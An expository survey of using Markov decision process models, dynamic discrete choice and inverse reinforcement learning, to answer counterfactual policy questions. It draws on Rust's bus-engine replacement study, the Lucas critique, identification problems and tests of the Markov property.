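# Answering What-If Questions with Markov Decision Process Models of People and Organisations

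## Treating a person or organisation as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At regular intervals, a decision maker looks at the current situation, takes one of the available actions, receives a payoff and moves, partly by chance, to a new situation. Engineers often know the payoffs and compute the best way to act. A researcher can also work backwards from a person's observed actions, assuming that they served the person's goals, to find which payoffs would make them the best choices. The researcher can then change another part of the model, such as a price or a tax, and compute the best way to act again. This answers a what-if, or counterfactual, question by predicting what the person would do under conditions that nobody has observed.

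Two research fields work this way, and they developed largely separately. Economists call their version dynamic discrete choice and mostly use it to forecast the effects of policy changes. Computer scientists call theirs inverse reinforcement learning and mostly use it to train machines from examples of expert behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both and gives a large example of each. The economics example comes from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with so little variation over time that past data cannot show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of car ownership to Danish behaviour under the high tax and re-solved it under other rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most Danes better off,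 raise revenue and reduce carbon emissions. In the machine-learning example, Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

### The parts of the model

An MDP has five ingredients.

- The states, written $s$, are the situations the decision maker can be in.
- The actions, written $a$, are the options open in each state.
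- The transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ give the chance of each next state $s'$, given the present state and action.
- The reward $r(s,a)$ is the payoff for one period from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Economists say flow payoff or utility.
- The discount factor $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on next period's value relative to this period's.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and action. If a past event still matters, the modeller has to include it in the state.

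A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. (In economics the same word usually means a government measure; here it always means a decision rule.) The value of a policy from state $s$ is the total reward that it brings on average, with later rewards discounted:

$$V_\pi(s)=E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]$$

The decision maker wants the policy with the highest value. Comparing all policies one by one would be hopeless, and the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, avoids it. In words, the value of a state is the most one can get by adding the reward now to the discounted average value of wherever one lands next. In symbols:

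$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

The unknown $V$ appears on both sides of the equation, so we can solve for it by iteration. Because $\beta$ is below 1, putting any guess for $V$ into the right-hand side gives a better guess, and repeating this converges to the only function that satisfies the equation. The expression in square brackets is the choice-specific value, $Q(s,a)$, which is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ if the decision maker acts as well as possible afterwards. The best policy is to take the action with the highest $Q$ in each state.

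The decision maker need not be a single person. In *Structural Models*, Galiani and Pantano (2021) let the optimising unit be an individual, a couple or a firm. They say the approach assumes that the modeller has correctly identified the unit's goal and that the unit finds the best choice for achieving it. They call a feature of the model "structural" if it stays the same when the environment changes. Re-solving the model under new conditions makes sense only if the reward, or whatever else the modeller carries over, is structural.

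### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Every month, Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company in Wisconsin, decided for each bus whether to keep the engine going with ordinary maintenance or replace it with a new or rebuilt one. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), a founding application of dynamic discrete choice, treated those decisions as the solution of an MDP.

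Zurcher supplied maintenance records on 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs. The engines Zurcher replaced had run for an average of more than five years and 200,000 miles. Rust estimated the model on the 104 most recently bought buses, which gave 8,156 monthly observations and only 60 engine replacements.

The model's state is the mileage since the last engine replacement, in 90 bins of 5,000 miles, and its actions are keep and replace. If Zurcher keeps the engine, the mileage moves up by zero, one or two bins, with probabilities that Rust estimated from the odometer readings. If he replaces it, the mileage resets to zero. The reward is minus the cost. Keeping an engine costs $c(x)$, the monthly operating cost at mileage $x$, and replacing it costs a lump sum plus $c(0)$. Rust fixed the monthly discount factor at 0.9999, which corresponds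 to a real interest rate of about 0.1 per cent a year.

Rust had no data on operating costs, and part of them existed only in Zurcher's judgement, because $c(x)$ includes the passengers' goodwill that the company loses when a bus breaks down. Rust therefore had to infer these costs from Zurcher's choices. For example, replacing an engine cost about 9,500 dollars on the newer buses and 7,500 on the 1975 models, yet Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines about 57,600 miles sooner. On Rust's estimates, Zurcher perceived monthly operating costs as rising by a little under 4 dollars for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses, against about 1.70 dollars on the older ones. This faster rise would make earlier replacement worthwhile despite the higher price.

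Rust asked how many engines a year Zurcher would install if they cost more or less than they actually did. Engine prices had barely changed in ten years, so a regression of past replacements on past prices could not answer this question. Rust instead changed the replacement cost in the MDP, re-solved the model, and computed how often a bus would get a new engine in the long run at that cost. Repeating this for a range of costs produces a demand curve.

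### Why a model of human choice needs randomness

In the Bellman equation, one action has the highest $Q$ in each state, leaving ties aside, so the best policy always takes that action. For the buses, the best policy is to keep an engine until it reaches a certain mileage and then replace it. Zurcher's replacements ranged from 82,400 to 387,300 miles, and no single threshold produces that spread. Under a deterministic policy, data with even one contrary decision has probability zero.

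Rust supposed that Zurcher knew things that the records do not show. The model represents this knowledge with taste shocks. A taste shock, written $\varepsilon(a)$, is a part of the reward for action $a$ that the decision maker sees and the analyst does not. A component failure that sends the bus into the shop might be a strongly negative shock to keeping an engine, and a driver's report that the bus is running smoothly might be a positive one. Full service bays would be a negative shock to replacing the engine. Zurcher takes the best action every month, but his choices look random to an analyst who cannot see the shocks. Rust thought it inconsistent to compute the best policy and then add an error term, as statisticians tend to do, because the decision maker would then plan as a perfect optimiser but depart from the plan at random.

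Three assumptions turn this idea into a formula. First, the shock adds to the reward, giving a total of $r(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$. Second, the shocks are new each period and, given the observed state and action, carry no information about later shocks or mileage. Third, each action's shock is drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution (also called type I extreme value), a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right.

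The decision maker now takes the action with the largest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$. With shocks of unit scale, and leaving out a constant that later cancels, the chance that action $b$'s total comes to no more than $x$ is $\exp(-e^{Q(s,b)-x})$. Action $a$ wins if its own total equals some $x$ and every other total is smaller. Multiplying these chances together and summing over all possible $x$ gives

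$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{Q(s,a)-x}\exp\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}\Big)dx=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

For shocks of a general scale $\sigma$, the result is

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{b}\exp\{Q(s,b)/\sigma\}}$$

Machine-learning researchers call this the softmax rule and economists call it the multinomial logit. Every action has some chance of being chosen, and better actions have a higher chance. As $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, the rule approaches always choosing the best action. The probabilities depend only on the differences in value between actions. For the 1975 buses, Rust's estimated chance of replacement levels off at about 7 per cent a month at very high mileage. By the softmax rule, keeping such an engine is worth about 2.6 units of $\sigma$ more than replacing it, or roughly 1,900 dollars at Rust's estimates.

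The shocks also change how the decision maker values the future, because there will be new shocks to take advantage of next month. If they average zero, the expected value of the best option is a smoothed maximum,

$$V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_a\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\},\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

and this pair is known as the soft Bellman equation. When $\beta$ is zero the future drops out, and what remains is the ordinary logit model that economists had long used for one-off choices.

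The formula assumes new shocks each month, independent of earlier ones, but an engine with a hidden defect in March probably still has it in April. Rust tested the assumption by checking whether last month's decision helped to predict this month's at the same mileage. He found no strong sign that it did for the 1975 buses, but he found one for the newer buses, possibly because those buses differed from one another in lasting ways that the model ignored.

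### The same rule from a reward for randomness

Machine learning came to the softmax rule from a different direction. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the decision maker has no hidden information and chooses probabilities directly. The objective includes a bonus for spreading them out, measured by entropy, $H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. In each state the decision maker picks the probabilities that maximise

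$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)+\lambda H(\pi)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on entropy. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, makes each $\pi(a|s)$ proportional to $\exp\{Q(s,a)/\lambda\}$. That is the softmax rule again, with $\lambda$ in place of $\sigma$. Putting these probabilities back into the objective gives $\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\{Q(s,a)/\lambda\}$, the same smoothed maximum as before. So the soft Bellman equation is the same too.

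*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) states the equivalence as a theorem. It assumes that the shocks are independent Gumbel draws with unit scale and mean zero, and that the entropy weight is 1. Under these conditions, if the two accounts have the same reward, discount factor and transition probabilities, they also have the same $Q$, choice probabilities and distribution of observed histories, so we cannot distinguish them from a record of states and actions, however long it is.

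Neither condition is very restrictive. If the shocks have a mean other than zero, every $Q$ shifts by the same constant and the choices stay the same. The scale $\sigma$ only has to equal $\lambda$. Doubling every reward along with $\sigma$ leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so we cannot infer the scale from choices alone, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows the standard practice in both fields of setting it to 1. Rewards are then measured in units of the shock scale. Rust could report them in dollars only because Zurcher also supplied the actual cost of a replacement.

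The agreement is less of a coincidence than it looks, because the entropy bonus equals the average taste shock that the decision maker receives from the chosen action. Someone who picks an action that they take one time in a hundred must have had an unusually good reason, which the model represents as a large taste shock. Under Gumbel shocks, the average shock for a chosen action is $-\sigma\log\pi(a|s)$, or about $4.6\sigma$ for a one-in-a-hundred action. Averaging this over actions, weighted by how often each is taken, gives exactly $\sigma H(\pi)$, the entropy bonus.

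Economists tend to find the entropy account odd if taken literally. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care how random their own behaviour is. Entropy can also be read more modestly, as a rule by which the analyst chooses, among all the policies that match certain averages in the data, the one that assumes least beyond them. The dispute does not affect predictions of choices, since the equations are the same. It matters more when someone asks whether a change would leave the decision maker better off, because only in the economists' account is the extra term a payoff that a person actually enjoys.

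However, a model can use a softmax formula and still fall outside the equivalence. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, uses the softmax rule but computes $Q$ from the ordinary Bellman equation. Its decision maker therefore chooses noisily but plans as if all its future choices would be perfect. Rust had objected to much the same inconsistency twenty years earlier.

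### Why a good fit does not settle a what-if question

In econometrics, a quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind at hand, together with the model's assumptions, would determine it uniquely (Lewbel, 2018, *The Identification Zoo*). Two models are observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same data. For example, if we know only that two numbers add up to 10, their sum is identified but the individual numbers are not, and the pairs (3, 7) and (4, 6) are observationally equivalent. Collecting more data of the same kind makes an estimate more precise, but it cannot identify a quantity that was not already identified.

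In the bus study, Rust compared the forward-looking model with a myopic one, in which $\beta$ is zero and Zurcher weighs only this month's costs. When operating costs had to rise linearly with mileage, the forward-looking model fitted the pooled data clearly better, with a log-likelihood (a measure of fit, where higher is better) of −300.3 against −306.6. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, later corrected a small error in how the original program sorted mileage into bins and reached the same conclusion. But when Rust let operating costs take any shape, both models scored −261.6, so the evidence for foresight depended on the assumed shape of the cost curve.

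Rust relied partly on outside knowledge to reject the myopic model, which implied that operating costs rose implausibly fast with mileage. Converted to dollars as before, the myopic estimates for the 1975 buses imply that monthly costs rise by about $70 for every 5,000 miles, compared with $1.70 under the forward-looking estimates.

The choice between the two models greatly affects the demand curve. Even in their straight-line versions, both predict the same number of replacements at the price Zurcher actually paid, 4,343 dollars in parts per engine, but the myopic model predicts more replacements at lower prices and fewer at higher ones. A higher price deters a planner less than someone who ignores the future, because the planner knows that putting off an expensive replacement will probably only delay the bill. All of the evidence comes from around the actual price, where the two curves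 cross.

Even a perfect fit to observed choices does not show that a model will forecast well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a modeller can take any observed choice probabilities and set the reward to their logarithm, $r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)$. The soft Bellman equation then gives every state a value of zero, and the softmax rule returns the observed probabilities exactly, whatever the decision maker wants.

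Suppose the bus company doubled the distance each bus covers in a month. Every state in this model would still have a value of zero, because that result does not depend on the transition probabilities. Re-solving the model would therefore give the same chance of replacement at each mileage as before, even though engines would wear out twice as fast. In Rust's forward-looking model, where operating costs rise steadily, Zurcher would take the faster wear into account. The logarithm is one of many rewards that explain the same choices equally well but can lead to different predictions when the transition probabilities change.

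## Stating the what-if question

The question "What would happen if Madison's buses covered twice the distance each month?" could mean several things. In one version, Zurcher does not know about the new timetable and keeps his old policy, replacing engines with the same monthly probability at each mileage as before. Answering this version requires only the observed choice probabilities and the new transition probabilities, not the rewards. Each bus would spend half as many months at any given mileage, so engines would have more miles on them, on average, when Zurcher replaced them.

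Alternatively, Zurcher hears about the timetable and works out a new best policy. The analyst then has to re-solve the model, which also requires the rewards and the discount factor. The timing of the news also matters. If the company announced the timetable a year ahead, Zurcher might change when he replaces engines before any bus had driven an extra mile. Todd and Wolpin (2023) note in *The Best of Both Worlds* that studies using dynamic models have generally assumed that a policy change comes as a surprise.

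The question might also be about one past case. Suppose Zurcher replaced a certain engine in a certain month, and someone wants to know whether he would have done so under the heavier timetable. His actual decision is evidence about that month's taste shocks, so the analyst has to account for it when working out what he would have done.

### Changes before and after people choose their policies

Causality researchers have formalised the difference between keeping an old policy and choosing a new one. In a causal model, arrows run from causes to effects, and an intervention changes a variable from outside. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends such models to games, in which several decision makers respond to one another. In its terms, a question is post-policy if the intervention comes after the players have settled on their policies, and pre-policy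 if it comes earlier and the players know about it. To answer a post-policy question, one solves the original game and then applies the intervention; for a pre-policy question, the order is reversed.

In the example, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system observes only whether the worker went, then decides whether to offer a job. The job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs 1 for a hard-working person and 2 for a lazy one. The game has several equilibria, meaning pairs of policies that are best responses to each other. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the system hires everyone. Since there are no graduates, the system's policy towards them is arbitrary, and it might reject them all.

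Suppose that someone forces the worker to attend university without informing the hiring system. If the system's policy is to reject graduates, the worker gets no job and an average payoff of −1.5 from attending. In the equilibria where the system hires graduates, the worker gets 3.5. Now suppose the system is told in advance that everyone must attend. A degree then carries no information about the worker, so the system's best response is to hire, and the worker gets 3.5 for certain. Hammond and colleagues work through a similar announced change, a lottery that sends half of all workers to university. The system again hires everyone, and the average worker gets 4.25.

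They fit both kinds of question into one diagram by giving each variable an extra node for the rule that generates it. This node holds the probabilities for a chance event or the policy for a decision. Arrows run from these nodes to the policies that depend on them, so changing one of the nodes can alter other players' policies, while changing only an action cannot. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the scheme to cases where each player sees only some of the interventions, such as when workers know about a lottery but the firm does not.

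A game with several equilibria can have several answers to the same question. Re-solving an MDP with taste shocks gives only one.

### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, economists were evaluating government policies with large statistical models, with equations for consumption, investment and wages fitted to past data. To forecast the effect of a new policy, they changed the policy variables and kept the fitted equations. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that such simulations could not show what a new policy would do, even if the same models made good short-term forecasts. The equations summarised how people had decided under the old government policy, and people who understood the new one would decide differently. This objection is now called the Lucas critique. In Markov decision process terms, the forecasters assumed that people would keep their old policies,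 but people would re-solve their decision problems under the new government policy.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit that refunds part of the price of new equipment. Economists had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming that firms expected them to be permanent. However, governments used the credits to fight recessions, and a temporary credit is meant to make firms buy now instead of later.

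Let $p$ be the probability that a credit in force this year continues next year, and $q$ the probability that a credit not in force starts next year. Firms discount at a rate $r$ and their equipment wears out at a rate $\delta$. In Lucas's model, switching the credit on raises the amount of equipment that firms want by an amount proportional to

$$1+r+(q-p)(1-\delta)$$

The term $1+r$ reflects the saving on equipment bought today, and the rest reflects what that equipment will be worth next year. If the credit is likely to continue, new equipment will still be cheap then, which lowers the value of what the firm already owns and makes buying now less attractive.

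With a discount rate of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent, the expression equals 0.29 for a permanent credit ($p=1$, $q=0$). For a credit that lasts one year and returns after five years on average ($p=0$, $q=0.2$), it equals 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year. He expected a smaller ratio if they took longer, but still thought the standard estimates could be several times too low.

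In an MDP of the firm, whether the credit is in effect would be part of the state, and $p$ and $q$ would be transition probabilities. A government that made its credits rarer or longer-lasting would change those probabilities, and re-solving the model would give the firm's new investment policy. The coefficients in a regression of past investment on past credits depend on the old $p$ and $q$.

Lucas also believed that shifts of this kind explained why forecasters had to keep re-estimating their equations. According to *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999), the evidence for that is mixed at best. The critique shows that a fitted rule of behaviour can change when policy changes, but the size of the change has to be measured and may sometimes be small.

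### What has to stay fixed

Heckman sets out a related argument that Jacob Marschak made in 1953. Suppose a government wants to tax a good that nobody has taxed before. If it had tried the tax already, an economist could look up what happened, adjust for other changes, and expect the same result. Without that history, the economist can use the fact that a tax changes the price. If sellers receive $P$ and the tax rate is $\tau$, buyers pay $P(1+\tau)$. Past price movements may show how much people buy and firms supply at each price. The economist then puts $P(1+\tau)$ into the demand curve and $P$ into the supply curve, and solves for the new price and quantity.

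This works only if the two curves stay the same after the tax starts and buyers treat the tax like any other price rise. The method would fail for a tax that varied at random in an economy where prices had always been certain, because no past data would show how buyers respond to uncertain prices. Lucas extended the argument to people who plan ahead, whose behaviour depends on the policy they expect.

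Both arguments depend on a structural feature, one that keeps its value when the policy changes. This property, called structural invariance, is always relative to a particular change. For example, Zurcher's view of what an old engine costs to run might stay the same when the price of a new engine changes but shift when the price of fuel rises.

Rust, who wrote the bus study, later doubted that truly invariant features exist. *The Limits of Inference with Theory* (Rust, 2014) gives the example of welfare benefits. In one study from 1983, only 69 per cent of the families who qualified for the main American cash welfare programme took part. Economists can explain this by including in the reward a penalty for stigma, the shame of claiming. But a government can change the stigma. Rust argues that the Reagan and Clinton administrations used the media to turn opinion against claimants. When the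 Reagan administration audited people on disability benefits, new applications fell sharply, and Rust could explain the full fall with his own models only by assuming that stigma had risen. That rise would have been hard to predict from data collected beforehand.

James Heckman replied that economists also have models of how preferences themselves evolve. On this view, preferences can change as long as the process that changes them stays the same. Rust answered that it is unclear which features of that process would stay the same. Kenneth Wolpin, whose book Rust was reviewing, partly conceded the point. He accepted that some of his forecasts, such as those for time limits on welfare, are not credible to anyone who believes the new policy would carry a different stigma.

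Todd and Wolpin recommend testing such a model by fitting it to people who were not offered a programme and checking its forecast for people who were. In 2006 they did this with a Mexican subsidy for school attendance, and Rust counts the result as a success. It is good evidence that the subsidy did not change the families' preferences, but it does not show that a campaign to shame claimants would leave their preferences unchanged. Rust still concludes that economists learn more by using such models than by avoiding them.

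### Kinds of change

It helps to say exactly which part of the model a question changes, because the same data can determine the answer for one kind of change but not for another. *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2015) classifies economists' what-if questions by the part of the model they change, and the applied studies below come from its survey.

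The simplest change adds a known amount to the reward, giving a new reward of $r(s,a)+g(s,a)$. The analyst must be able to state $g$ before estimating the model. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) studied teachers in rural India whose bonuses depended on how many classes they attended.

Other questions change a reward by a percentage, to $(1+\lambda)\,r(s,a)$. Das, Roberts and Tybout (2007) studied firms' decisions to export and the effects of subsidies that cut the cost of entering a foreign market by some percentage. The amount of such a subsidy depends on the entry cost, which the analyst has to infer from the firms' choices.

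The two kinds are easy to confuse. In the bus study, "What if an engine cost 1,000 dollars more?" adds a known amount, if the analyst can convert dollars into the model's units. "What if replacing an engine cost 10 per cent more?" multiplies a total that the analyst may not know. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that this total could include the labour of rebuilding an engine, minus the resale value of the old one, so it could vary with mileage.

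A change can also remove an action or add one. Crawford and Shum (2005) asked what would happen if patients could not switch medications, to see how much experimentation mattered. Removing an action can also remove states, if the state records what the person did last. Adding an action takes more information, since the analyst has to supply its reward, its transition probabilities and the distribution of its taste shocks. Rosenzweig and Wolpin (1993) added the option of insurance to their model of farmers in rural India.

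Changes to the transition probabilities alter what is likely to happen next. Chan, Hamilton and Papageorge (2016) studied a breakthrough in HIV treatment that affected the chance of infection, and asked what it was worth and how it changed risky behaviour. Doubling the buses' monthly mileage also changes the transition probabilities, as does a government decision to change how long credits last in Lucas's tax credit example.

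Finally, a what-if question can be about what one group would do if it had another group's rewards. To study racial gaps in the labour market, Keane and Wolpin (2010) replaced the preferences and other features of minority women in their model with those of white women. Rust reports their finding that giving Black women the welfare stigma estimated for white women would have a relatively small effect on welfare participation. To answer such a question, the analyst must know the level of each group's rewards and measure them on a common scale.

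One policy can combine several kinds of change. A five-year limit on welfare removes the option of claiming after the fifth year. It also expands the state, because a claimant now has to keep track of how many years are left.

### Behaviour and welfare

A what-if question can be about what people would do or whether they would be better off. In an MDP, the answer about behaviour is a new set of choice probabilities, and the answer about welfare is the change in the decision maker's value $V(s)$. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that data that are enough to answer the welfare question are always enough to answer the behavioural one, but the reverse is not always true.

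To see why, suppose that a cold month costs the bus company a fixed amount per bus, whether Zurcher keeps the engine or replaces it. The cost has no effect on his choices, because it is the same for both actions and he cannot influence the weather. His choices therefore contain no information about its size. If winters became longer, a model with a cost of 10 dollars and one with a cost of 1,000 dollars would predict the same replacements but very different added costs for the company.

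The value $V(s)$ also covers only the person or organisation in the model. If a hospital's MDP omits what its patients want, a rise in the hospital's value does not mean that its patients are better off.

### Marschak's maxim

Marschak observed that different decisions require different knowledge, and that an analyst may not need to recover the whole model to answer a question. This is known as Marschak's maxim. For example, Heckman notes that an analyst needs the demand curve, but not the supply curve, to find how an externally set price change would affect consumers' welfare. For some decisions, the ratios of a few parameters are enough.

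Sometimes an analyst can forecast the effect of an entirely new policy without an MDP or even an estimate of anyone's preferences. Todd and Wolpin consider a proposed benefit $b$ for unmarried mothers who do not work. Each woman has income $y$ from other sources and could earn a wage $w$. Without the benefit, she can spend $y$ if she does not work and $y+w$ if she does. The benefit raises the first amount to $y+b$ and leaves the second unchanged.

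A woman with other income of $y+b$ and a wage of $w-b$ already has those two options. For example, with a benefit of 150 dollars a week, a woman who has 100 dollars from other sources and could earn 400 dollars would have 250 dollars at home or 500 dollars at work. A woman with 250 dollars of other income and a wage of 250 dollars has the same options under current policy. To forecast the employment rate of women like the first under the new benefit, the analyst looks up the current employment rate of women like the second. Repeating this for every woman in the sample and averaging the differences between the forecast and current rates gives the effect of the programme. The analyst can try other benefit levels by changing the matches.

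The method still assumes that women with different wages and other incomes do not differ systematically in how much they dislike working. It also needs suitable matches in the data, which cannot exist when the benefit exceeds the wage, because nobody earns a negative wage. The analyst must also know what women who stay at home could have earned, but surveys usually record wages only for people who work. The match also fails if claiming the benefit carries a stigma, because the woman with 250 dollars of her own has the same money without having to claim it.

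## Choosing the states, the actions and the decision maker

Rust's model has two actions, keeping an engine or replacing it, but Zurcher had other options. He could put an older bus "out to pasture" on charter work and low-mileage routes, or hold it as a spare, which would delay the need for a new engine. Rust knew about these options but left them out because they would have made the model much more complex and his sample was small.

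Leaving out an action can distort a what-if answer even when the model fits the data. If the timetable became heavier, Zurcher might give the hardest driving to the buses with the newest engines. Rust's model lets him respond only by changing when he replaces engines, so it could mispredict the number of replacements. A missing action may show up in the transition probabilities. In Rust's data, a bus drove about 170 fewer miles a month for every extra 100,000 miles on its odometer. This would be consistent with older buses getting lighter work, although the estimate is just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold.

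### How much of the past the state should hold

For the buses, the Markov property means that two engines with 150,000 miles on them have the same chance of reaching 155,000 next month, however quickly each got to 150,000. Rust checked this by predicting each bus's monthly mileage from its mileage in the previous two months, after subtracting the bus's own average. Busier-than-usual months tended to follow one another. Each extra 100 miles last month predicted about 42 extra miles this month, and each extra 100 miles the month before predicted another 18. When Rust sorted the mileage into 5,000-mile bins, last month's mileage was no longer significant at the 1 per cent level, probably because the bins hide most of the variation, and he kept the simpler state.

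That choice matters for some what-if questions. Suppose the company wanted to keep the same few buses on its busiest routes all year. Zurcher would expect those buses to keep wearing quickly, but in the model, heavy use in one month doesn't make heavy use in the next more likely.

The usual remedy is to add more of the past to the state. In the binned data, a bus moves up by zero, one or two bins a month, so recording last month's movement would turn 90 states into 270, and recording the last two months' movements would turn them into 810. Rust had only 60 engine replacements to learn from about how Zurcher behaves across all of these states.

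### A formal test of the Markov property

In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) developed a test that works for states with many continuous variables. They applied it to eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes to find out how many hours of data the state needed. The state for each hour held the person's average blood glucose, carbohydrate intake and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose.

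If the present state and action contain everything relevant, then the error in predicting the next state from them should be unrelated to anything earlier. The test therefore needs two predictions. A "forward learner" predicts the next state from the present state and action, and a "backward learner" uses the same information to guess the previous state and action. Multiplying the two errors together and averaging over the data should give roughly zero. In symbols, for any functions $g$ and $h$,

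$$E\Big[\big\{g(s_{t+1})-E[g(s_{t+1})|s_t,a_t]\big\}\big\{h(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})-E[h(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})|s_t,a_t]\big\}\Big]=0$$

The average is zero if either prediction is exactly right, so small errors in both have little effect, which matters because machine-learning predictions are never exact. Shi and colleagues made the predictions with random forests, which average many decision trees, and tested each forest on people whose data they had not used to fit it. They tried 100 random choices of $g$ and $h$, repeated the comparison for hours further apart, and took the largest average. If it was larger than chance would plausibly produce, they rejected the Markov property.

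The p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the Markov property holds) was 0.001 or lower when the state included one, two or three hours of records, and 0.068 when it included four. Shi and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.01, so they chose four hours.

They also used the records to learn an insulin policy for each length of history, and estimated how well each policy would work for patients whose data they had held back. On a scale where zero is perfect control, the policy based on one hour of history scored −90.8, two hours −57.5, four hours −52.6 and eight hours −54.9. Four hours was the best of the ten lengths they tried, but most of the gain came from adding the second hour.

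*Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) compares this test with a later one by Zhou and colleagues (2023), which replaces the random forests with a neural network that generates possible next states. In simulations, the 2020 test sometimes rejected the Markov property too often when it was true, so Shi considers the later test's p-values more reliable. On the diabetes data, the later test gave p-values of 0.010 for two hours, 0.030 for three and 0.240 for four. At a threshold of 0.05 both tests select four hours, but at the original threshold of 0.01 the later test would not reject three hours. *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process* (2024) also addresses how to choose this length.

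Sometimes no fixed length of history is enough. Shi and colleagues simulated a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a player who listens hears it behind the correct door 70 per cent of the time. Every past sound carries some information about the tiger's location, so adding more recent sounds to the state never makes the earlier ones irrelevant. At a threshold of 0.1, the test rejected the Markov property in well over half of the simulations in almost every setting. When they added the tiger's true location to the state, the test rejected the property about as rarely as it should. Rejection at every length therefore suggests that the state is missing a hidden variable.

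For a model of a person, this test covers only half of the assumption. It checks whether the past helps to predict the next state, but assumes that the person's choices depend only on the present state. Rust checked the other half by adding last month's decision to the model of this month's decision. Passing either test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a small sample may not reveal a real violation, and Shi notes that the 2020 and 2023 tests would miss some violations however much data there was.

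### Hidden reasons that last

Rust assumed that Zurcher's hidden reasons, the taste shocks, do not last and do not affect later mileage. In symbols:

$$p(s',\varepsilon'|s,\varepsilon,a)=p(s'|s,a)\,q(\varepsilon'|s')$$

Both parts are doubtful for the buses. If Zurcher moved a bus with a weak engine to an easier route, his hidden knowledge would affect its mileage. A weak engine would also stay weak from month to month.

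A lasting weakness in some engines can mislead the analyst about running costs. Zurcher would tend to replace weak engines early, so most of those still running at 250,000 miles would be unusually good ones. An analyst who did not know this would conclude that old engines are cheap to run. If engine prices then rose and Zurcher kept weak engines for longer, those engines would cost more to run than the model predicts, and he would probably replace them sooner than it predicts.

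When Rust checked last month's decisions, he found signs of such lasting reasons in the newer buses (p = 0.004). He suggested dividing the buses into groups whose members are more alike.

An analyst can also let the shocks persist, but then the hidden reasons become part of the state, and the analyst has to average over every path they might have taken. *Inference in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Serially Correlated Unobserved State Variables* (Norets, 2009) develops a way to do this by simulation. *Linear IV Regression Estimators for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2018) instead uses instrumental variables, which are related to the observed state but not to the hidden one.

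### Shocks that add to the reward

Adding the shock to the reward implies that a hidden reason is worth the same amount whatever the mileage or the price of an engine. Suppose that most of Zurcher's hidden reasons are extra hours of work for his mechanics, and that inflation doubles every cost, including wages. His choices should stay the same, because the costs have not changed relative to one another. But an analyst who doubled only the costs in $r(s,a)$ and left the shocks unchanged would predict that his decisions will follow mileage more closely.

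The analyst can check the assumption by comparing the size of the shocks in settings with different costs. Rust's estimates allow a rough check. Dividing the actual cost of a replacement by its estimated cost in shock units gives a shock scale of about 810 dollars for the newer buses and 746 dollars for the 1975 ones. Replacement cost about 26 per cent more on the newer buses, so if the scale rose in proportion to cost, theirs would be about 943 dollars. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out either a constant scale or a proportional one.

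The shape of the shocks' distribution is another assumption, and a later section deals with what happens when it is unknown.

### An environment that stays the same

A stationary model has the same rewards and transition probabilities in every period. Rust's data cover more than ten years, and he found that buses drove about 300 miles a month more after 1979, controlling for the other variables in his regression. Transition probabilities estimated from all the data would average over the periods before and after the change, and might describe neither well. A forecast from a stationary model also assumes that nothing will change except what the question changes.

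The simplest check is to fit the model to the early and late years separately and compare the estimates. Shi also describes methods that search for the date of a change. These checks are best done before testing for memory, because an unnoticed change can look like a violation of the Markov property. If the timetable became heavier halfway through the data, a bus's past mileage would help to predict its future mileage, but only because it indicates which timetable was in force.

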